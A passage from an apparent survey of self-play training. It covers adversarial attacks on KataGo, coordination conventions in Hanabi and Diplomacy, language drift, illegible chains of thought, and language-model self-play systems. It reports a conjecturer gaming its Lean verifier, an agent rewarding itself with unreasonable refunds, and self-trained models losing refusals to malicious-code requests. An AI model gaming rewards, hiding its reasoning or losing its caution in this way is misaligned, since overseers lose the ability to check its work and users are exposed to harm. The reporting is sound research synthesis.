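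Adding rounds to the loop improves the test only if the new adversaries are good at finding weaknesses. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims, so these victims might have seemed robust. But the ninth adversary beat every victim in the series, including those three. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first partly successful attack they found.

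Each adversary in the loop started from the previous one, which limited the variety of attacks. AlphaStar's main exploiters were reset to a model that imitated human play after each attack. Developers of a model lineage could also start attackers from different points, and reserve some of them for testing only. These attackers would still establish only a minimum level of exploitability, since a better attack might succeed where they failed.

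### How much harder the attacks became

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more. The original adversary had made little progress against the undefended network for several hundred GPU-days, then quickly learned to beat it even at high visits. The new adversary that won 81% of its games against the ninth victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress stalled after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The other new adversary's win rate also fell, from 91% to 5%.

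The defence helped much less at low search. The first of these new adversaries needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, reaching that level faster than the original adversary had against the undefended network. Starting from a strong existing attack can reduce the compute needed even further. The big adversary learned to beat the May 2024 network in 293 additional GPU-days. It never trained against more than 1,024 visits, but still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. High search therefore defends better against some attacks than others, and the researchers could not predict which attacks would overcome it.

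Defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. Across the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore see two ways forward. One is to find attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train on many more of them. The other is to find a training method that lets a victim learn more from each attack.

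The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still includes circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may give a program little reason to explore. Both sides use the same network, so the side that could attack a ring also rates it as safe and plays elsewhere. The training games therefore rarely contain the capture that would correct the error. Wu estimates in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

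However, none of the experiments replaced self-play with another way of choosing opponents, such as a league. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Lack of experience cannot fully explain the weakness either, because the ninth victim had trained against many cyclic attacks and still lost to new ones.

Wu suggests that the network uses a shortcut to count liberties. At each point, it could add up the counts from neighbouring points and pass on the total. This works when a group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties more than once and judges the ring to be safer than it is. A correct method would be harder to learn and would rarely make a difference in self-play. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

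Small changes to a position support the idea that the ring itself matters. In one 11-by-11 position that Black should win, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone and broke the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. Wang and colleagues also found that breaking a ring changed activity in a few channels of one layer of KataGo's network, and that training on cyclic positions had a similar effect there.

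The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's account that depends on convolutions. A comment on *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* offers a more general hypothesis, that a network needs extra memory to avoid double counting because it has to track which points it has already covered. This does not explain the gift attack, but it fits well with the self-play explanation, because training would give a network little reason to replace a shortcut that skips this tracking when rings are rare.

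There is less evidence that KataGo learned the wrong goal. Its network predicts a win until shortly before the capture, which indicates that it misjudges who is winning. More search also makes the mistake less common, whereas a program skilfully pursuing another goal should do so more effectively with more search. Misjudging the position and pursuing the wrong goal are not fully distinct here, because the search relies on the network's predictions and can steer towards positions that the network wrongly rates as won. But the training signal never drifted. Every version of KataGo learned from the actual results of its games, and those games seldom exposed the error.

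## Private conventions in cooperative and language games

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, because many conventions can score equally well, and a policy that has learned one may be useless to a partner that has learned another.

### Two conventions with the same score

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide.

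| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

A policy that keeps left with probability $p$ trains with a copy of itself. Keeping left then earns $p$ on average, and keeping right earns $1-p$. If $p$ starts at 0.51, left is slightly better, so training raises $p$, which makes left better still, until the policy always keeps left. If $p$ starts at 0.49, training lowers it until the policy always keeps right.

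Policies from separate runs score a perfect 1 with their own copies but average 0.5 with each other, because half of the pairs have settled on different sides. Training with a league of past generations would not help, since the whole lineage shares one convention.

### Hanabi with partners and strangers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap in the card game Hanabi. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and work together to play cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. They can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so partners benefit from agreeing on extra meanings for a hint.

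The researchers' remedy, *other-play*, trains a policy with a partner that uses the same policy under a random relabelling of the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

$J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules unchanged. In Hanabi these are permutations of the colours. A convention such as "blue means discard your first card" stops working when the colours may be relabelled for one player, because a card that is blue to one may be red to the other.

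Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired every agent with a copy of itself and with the other 11 trained by the same method. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
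| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents score almost identically when paired with copies of themselves, so those scores can't be used to tell which agents can work with unfamiliar partners. In one failed pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second". Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents, but these did not score well with unfamiliar partners.

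Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high score with separately trained agents is weak evidence that an agent can work with people.

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the labels. A rule that any colour hint means "play your fifth card" survives every permutation of the colours, and one of the other-play agents learned it. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 points with copies of themselves, 17.36 with strangers and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human play. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) still found large gaps between other-play agents' scores with copies and with strangers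 in games of three to five players. Its own agent had a smaller gap, but scored slightly lower with copies.

Other-play cannot help in the driving game, because every policy scores 0.5 if the partner's left and right are swapped half the time. The drivers need information from outside the game, such as which side people drive on.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe but need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they coordinate through their moves. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

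In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version, where alliances are impossible, it beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%. In the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%.

| Lone agent | Six other players | Lone agent's score |
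|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human data | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

Even two runs of the same method could not work together. The agent with a human start did very well among human-like players and very badly among DORA agents, so its strength depended on the other players. To get this result, the researchers drew its candidate moves from a frozen model that imitated human play throughout training, and stopped training early.

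Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced these restrictions with a KL penalty towards human play. In the planning step before each move, player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a fixed policy that imitates human games. If the others' play stays the same, the best policy tilts human play towards high-value moves, just as the penalty in language-model training tilts the reference policy towards high-reward answers. Suppose one move is worth a percentage point more of the final score than another. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ the factor is $e^{100}$, and human habit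 hardly matters.

The agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the players had a range of $\lambda$ values, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves using the lowest value. It therefore models the other players as acting roughly as people do while it searches for a strong reply. AlphaStar's training also penalized departures from human play, but mainly to help the agent explore.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, and DORA scored 13%. Fifty games per agent are too few to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large. Three experts, who did not know which agent was which, all picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

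Agents that started from human play but had no penalty for departing from it drifted away from it, predicting human moves less and less accurately as self-play continued. In Hanabi, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also keeps the same human-imitation policy as the anchor throughout training to stop the final policy from drifting away from human conventions.

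### When the convention is a language

Language models trained on human text start with a convention that people share. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained models on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree on a deal.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the negotiators. When they updated both sides of the conversation, the models moved away from human language. The researchers report this in a single sentence, without figures or examples. To prevent this drift, they froze one side and gave the other a round of imitation training on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

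The learner's average score against the frozen model rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. With an added planning step, the model scored 8.3 against the frozen model and 4.6 against people, who agreed to a deal only 57.2% of the time. Models that used training or planning to maximize points often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen model than on people. Their language stayed readable, but they had adapted to a partner that gave in more easily than people did. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a modified version of this game and found that self-play made the dialogues less diverse.

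*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss of human language directly. One model translated French captions into English, a second translated the English into German, and training rewarded both models only for the German. The researchers scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

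With no safeguard, the German improved by 11.3 points while the English fell by 10.2. The English became ungrammatical and repetitive, with invented words such as "cfighting". This is *language drift*, in which a model's words stop following human usage because training rewards only success at the task. With a limit on the length of the English messages, the English still fell by 6 points. Freezing the first model preserved its English but limited the gain in German to 5.3 points.

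Lu and colleagues' remedy, *seeded iterated learning*, repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current student to make a teacher, and train the teacher briefly on the task.
2. Have the teacher translate a set of captions.
3. Train the student for a limited number of steps to imitate those translations.

The German improved by 12.6 points and the English kept its original score. The researchers think this happened because a short period of imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones. In most rounds, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. When they stopped the procedure and returned to ordinary training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving, so the procedure had not removed the pressure to drift.

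A simpler alternative mixes imitation of the original human translations into every update. With a low weight on imitation, the English still drifted. The highest weight preserved the English slightly better than seeded iterated learning did, but lowered the German score by 3.6 points. In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that mixing in imitation can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the model fit human text less well. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

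### What moved and what the remedies cost

The training signal stayed fixed in all these experiments, and the agents kept scoring better on it. But the designers also wanted agents that people could understand and work with, and the signal did not include that. The Hanabi and DORA agents never learned this, while the translation models learned it from human text and later lost it. This is closer to pursuing an incomplete signal than to changing goals, but as with drift, the training score rises while results on an outside test get worse.

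Most of the remedies pull the policy back towards human behaviour, through a penalty or through regular imitation training. Whether this helps or hurts the score depends on what is scored. A Diplomacy agent playing with people needs to fit in with them to score well, so the penalty improved its results. In the translation game, only the German was scored, and a strong pull towards human English made the German worse. Seeded iterated learning avoided this loss, but it ties the policy less closely to human language, because after the start each student learns only from its teacher, not from human text.

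### Reasoning that nobody has to read

Developers now often train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, and then an answer, and a verifier scores only the answer. The model is in effect both sender and receiver of its chain of thought, so the reward does not depend on whether anyone else can follow it.

Some models trained this way produce reasoning that is hard to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026) note in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers reported poor readability and a mixture of English and Chinese. A language penalty made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Removing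 the illegible parts considerably reduced accuracy, so the models made some use of them.

In Jose's tests, however, Claude models were more legible. The LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* includes the argument that inhuman reasoning should become rarer as long as it is less efficient than English, and the observation that models newer than OpenAI's o3 seem to use it less or not at all. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small model rewarded for unreadable reasoning did not develop any that helped it solve problems. But Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point to an exception in GPT-6 Astra, which plans its moves in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in its own algebraic shorthand.

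Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift depends on whether a task is new to the model. They trained three small models on school mathematics, each five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitating worked solutions. They then showed other small models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve few of the problems before training, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve many, there was almost no difference.

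Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another's output than models trained to imitate written solutions did. This resembles the Hanabi result, although these models trained without partners. Because the comparison was with imitation-trained models, it does not show how much each model's legibility fell during reinforcement learning. The readers were also small language models, not people.

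The same paper proves that rewarding only the answer puts no limit on language drift, and that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the paper measures drift as the KL divergence from human answers as well as human text. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that reasons in exactly their words but is right 99.9% of the time has already drifted by 0.37 on this measure, and its drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human reasoning followed by correct answers would mean the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write a correct argument that people rarely think of but can easily read, and this would still count as drift.

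A model's readable reasoning can also fail to match its answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) studied a model that draws boxes around objects in images and was rewarded only for the position of the box. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but the share of all samples in which the model placed the box correctly while naming the wrong kind of object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%.

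Jiao and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to reason well while remaining understandable to a weaker one. A "senior" model and a frozen copy of its starting version, the "junior", wrote each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model wrote each word. A verifier scored the final answer, and only the senior learned. The table compares this tandem training with ordinary reinforcement learning and with KL penalties towards the same frozen model. The second column shows the percentage of competition problems the senior solved alone in at least one of four attempts, and the third shows how much of that score remained when the two models alternated reasoning steps.

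| Training | Solved alone | Score kept with junior | Junior's surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The strong penalty made the reasoning more predictable to the junior but lowered the score by more than five points. Tandem training achieved most of the same gain in predictability with almost no loss in problems solved, although it took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. In the ordinary run, the junior's surprise rose from 0.114 at step 120 to 0.129 at step 200, while the senior's score rose from 53.1% to 55.6%, so the reasoning became less legible as the senior became more skilled. Predictability to a frozen model is only a stand-in for human understanding, and Jiao and colleagues did not test whether people found the tandem model's reasoning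 easier to follow.

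## Language-model self-play with a fixed target or checker

In the reasoning experiments above, people wrote the problems and a verifier marked the answers. Self-play could reduce the need for human-written problems, but ordinary text has no rule like checkmate to decide who has won. Some systems therefore train the model to match a fixed set of human answers. Others have the model write its own tasks and use a checker to mark the solutions.

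### Learning to match human answers

*SPIN*, short for self-play fine-tuning, is a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. It needs a set of prompts with human answers, and each round has three steps:

1. Freeze the current model $\pi^k$ and have it answer the prompts.
2. Pair each of its answers, $y'$, with the human answer $y$ to the same prompt $x$.
3. Train a new model $\pi$ to raise the probability of the human answers by more than it raises the probability of the frozen model's answers.

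Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write the quantity that step 3 maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^k(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi^k(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The SPIN paper interprets its training method as a game between a player that tries to tell human text from model text and a player that tries to write text the first cannot distinguish from human text. One network plays both parts. The score for how human an answer looks is the ratio of the network's new probability for that answer to its old one, and the same ratio determines what the network will write next.

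If the frozen model already gives each answer exactly as often as people do, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, and the expression inside $\ell$ averages zero whatever the new model is. Because $\ell$ is concave, its average cannot exceed $\ell(0)$. The frozen model already reaches that value, so no change to the weights improves the score and training stops.

If every round found the exact maximum, the next model would be

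$$\pi^{k+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^k(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^k(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the distribution of human answers. Suppose people answer a question with A 80% of the time and with B otherwise, and the model starts at 50% for each. Its probability of A then depends on $\beta$:

| Round | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
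| 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 80% | 94% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the model overshoots and then oscillates indefinitely. Real training takes a limited number of steps per round, which dampens these oscillations. A model that reaches 80% stays there in all three cases.

The score for a given answer changes every round because it depends on the previous model, but the human answers fix the point where training stops. They also limit what SPIN can achieve, because it pushes the model towards the human answer even when the model's own answer is better. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that such cases give a misleading signal, and that nothing in SPIN limits how large the implied reward can grow. Their version keeps the reward within bounds by penalising its square, and it outperformed earlier self-play methods in their tests.

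### Writing tasks and solving them

Proposer–solver systems do without human answers. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single model plays both roles, and the tasks concern short Python programs. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer writes a task.
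2. Python runs the code, which filters out invalid tasks and supplies a correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. The solver earns a reward for correct answers and the proposer for tasks the solver can learn from. Both rewards update the same weights.

R-Zero, also from 2025, applies the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language. It trains two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how the Solver answers each question $q$ several times. If $s(q)$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

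$$R(q) = \min\big(s(q),\, 1-s(q)\big) - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

The first term is largest when half of the attempts agree. The second penalizes repetition, where $|C|/|B|$ is the share of questions in the current batch $B$ that are worded like $q$. The Challenger is then frozen and the Solver trains on its questions, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the majority and 0 otherwise.

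No step in R-Zero checks whether the majority answer is correct. Suppose the Solver gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. The question earns the Challenger the highest possible reward for difficulty, and the Solver then trains towards the wrong answer. An ambiguous question that splits the Solver evenly between two readings earns the same reward.

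| System | Source of tasks | What decides whether an answer is good | Can training change the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | People | Match with human answers | No |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python, a true verifier | No |
| R-Zero | The model | Majority vote among the Solver's own answers | Yes |

Even with a true verifier, only the solver's reward signal is fixed. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver is doing, so the same task can receive a different reward in different generations. This is deliberate, since tasks should get harder as the solver improves. However, Python can only check whether an answer is correct, so it can't verify that a task is worth learning.

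### Entropy collapse

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tracked it while training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by Absolute Zero's method. Entropy fell in both, but it fell less in a 3-billion-parameter run without updates for the proposer role, possibly because the standard method trains the same weights on two rewards at once.

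A model with low entropy tries fewer approaches. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 10% to 30%. With 50 attempts per problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from over 99% to 52%, because it now almost never solves the second problem.

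Chae and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern on programming and mathematics tests. The self-play models did better than their starting models when given few attempts and worse when given many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. They argue that self-play cannot produce solutions outside the starting model's range. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up during training. Easier tasks might make such solutions less rare.

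Absolute Zero's proposer did write harder tasks over time. Absolute Zero also tested a proposer reward that, like R-Zero's, peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. This reward had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%, so aiming for medium difficulty is not enough to prevent the collapse.

### Old skills in new wording

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. A Challenger can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story around the same calculation, such as turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

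Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training while repetition rose. They had GPT-4o judge whether new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed above its starting value of 49.2.

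Their remedy, R-Diverse, stores questions from all previous rounds. Another model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, which removes most of the story. The Challenger receives a penalty if the program closely resembles that of any stored question or is too similar to the collection as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, to prevent forgetting. Like AlphaStar's league, this store exposes the current generation to more than its immediate predecessor.

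R-Diverse improved through all five rounds and reached 52.6 with the smaller model. It reached 49.6 without the store and 50.5 without the program-based comparison. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Difficulty remained well matched to the Solver. On 200 questions from each round, the Solver that the Challenger wrote them for got 47% to 50.5% right, judged against GPT-4o's answers. But R-Diverse trains the Solver on majority votes, so more varied questions do not correct a mistake that most of the votes share.

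### Narrowing curricula

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured which topics R-Zero's questions covered. It grouped about 12,500 human competition problems into 128 clusters by meaning, then assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster. The starting model's questions covered 89 clusters, but R-Zero's covered only 65. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

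Mishra's system, Prism, pays the questioner more for neglected topics:

$$r(q) = g(p)\left(1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the Solver's level of agreement on the question. The function $g$ peaks at 75% agreement and is zero below 50% and above 90%. The count $n_c$ is how often the questioner has recently visited the question's cluster, and $\bar n$ is the average over clusters. Compared with a question in R-Zero's most crowded cluster, an equally difficult question earns about six times as much in an unvisited cluster and 2.8 times as much in a cluster with an average number of visits. A question that is too hard, with agreement below 50%, earns nothing even in an unvisited cluster.

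| Questions from | Clusters covered | Share in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

These figures are good evidence that R-Zero's questions narrowed. Prism's wider coverage is less surprising, because its reward uses the same clusters as the test. The clusters come from human problems, so Prism depends on data from outside self-play.

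The evidence that wider coverage makes a better solver is weaker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Changing the weight of 5 in the formula to 1 or 8 lowered Prism's score to 78.3% and 78.8% respectively, below R-Zero's. Prism's gains on two other benchmarks were larger, at nearly four points. Mishra describes a new R-Zero run under matching conditions, but five of its seven scores equal those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this, so the comparison may be less controlled than it appears.

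### A proposer that games a true verifier

R-Zero's problems might seem to come from its unreliable checker. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, show that a proposer can also go wrong when the checker is sound. They trained on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model served as a Solver, a Conjecturer that writes practice theorems and a Guide that grades them. In each round:

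1. For every unsolved theorem, the Conjecturer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The Solver attempts each theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The Solver trains on correct proofs of theorems that it solves in at most half of its attempts.
5. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is zero for theorems that the Solver never solves or that are among the easiest 30%.

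When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer learned an easy way to satisfy the difficulty score. More than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The Solver had more solvable practice theorems than before but proved fewer of the original ones. Lean checked every proof correctly, but it did not test whether the theorems were useful.

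The full system, Self-Guided Self-Play, ran for 200 rounds and overtook a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each theorem. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and the estimate for the full system was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. The full system eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary run never solved, although it had twice as many attempts. This suggests that practice tasks can make rare solutions reachable, and that Absolute Zero's apparent ceiling need not apply to all self-play.

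The other comparisons help to explain the result:

- With the Guide removed, the estimated final solve rate was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full system. Repeated curve fits differed by about 1.1%, so this gap is small.
- With a frozen Conjecturer, the Solver mastered the available kinds of practice theorem and then had little left to learn from them. The result was still better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
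- With a Conjecturer that did not see the unsolved theorems and had no Guide, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
- With a different learning rule for the Solver, entropy collapsed. The Solver then either always or never solved each practice theorem, so the Conjecturer earned almost no reward and stopped improving.

The Guide is a frozen judge, and people shaped its standard. The researchers read practice theorems from a long trial run, identified flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They expect that much harder theorems would require a Guide that learns too, so the judge would no longer be fixed.

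### Behaviour that the checker does not score

A verifier for code or proofs also has nothing to measure when a user asks for help with a crime. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four Absolute Zero models before and after self-play. They used HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful requests, SALAD-Bench, which contains more than 21,000, and RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code.

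| Starting model | HarmBench, safe responses | SALAD-Bench, safe responses | RedCode-Gen, refusals | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

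Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, which they interpret as cumulative damage from self-training. One model's 4.5-point drop on a set of 400 requests could be partly chance. But every model declined on every safety test, and SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the declines.

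### A separate experiment with memory

The paper's most striking result came from changing a model's prompt, without self-play or any change to its weights. The researchers had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion parameters, work on software problems for three rounds and summarise strategies from its attempts. When they added these strategies to the model's prompt and tested it on RedCode-Gen, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

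Deleting the notes would restore the original model exactly, whereas undoing Absolute Zero's changes requires an old checkpoint or more training. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. In a simulated customer service job, another agent with a memory behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed within ten rounds. Neither result shows how weights change over generations.

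### What self-play adds to ordinary fine-tuning

The Absolute Zero models had little safety alignment to lose before self-play, although Shao and colleagues describe the results as an erosion of the models' initial safety alignment. Two of the four starting models were base models, which had not had safety training, and the coder models refused less than a third of requests for malicious code even before self-play.

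Some of the decline may reflect greater competence. On a fifth benchmark, HEx-PHI, the researchers counted a response as safe unless it received the worst of five scores, given for fully carrying out the harmful request. A clumsy attempt to help counted as safe, so a model could become less "safe" by getting better at following instructions. Greater competence cannot explain the loss of refusals on RedCode-Gen, where only a clear refusal counted as safe, but a model that practised only coding tasks may have learned to write code whenever asked.

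Two other systems in the study started from more cautious models and also became less safe. AgentGen fine-tunes a safety-trained Llama model on planning tasks that a language model generates. SEAgent learns to use a computer through increasingly difficult generated tasks. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% afterwards, and it carried out some harmful instructions that it had refused before training. These results show that training on generated tasks can weaken a model's existing caution, but they don't show that self-play is the cause.

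A further test by Shao and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it is. They found no harmful content in Absolute Zero's self-generated data. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on the tasks that the 7-billion-parameter coder had solved correctly during self-play. Its rate of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, more than twice the drop from self-play reinforcement learning, which had lowered it to 63.5%.

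*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same order without self-play. The researchers took four alignment-trained models and trained them further on human-written mathematics or programming problems, either by imitation of solutions or by reinforcement learning with a verifier. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and power-seeking, which gave 60 comparisons for each method.

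| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clear shifts | 18 | 3 |
| No meaningful change | 32 | 47 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 10 |

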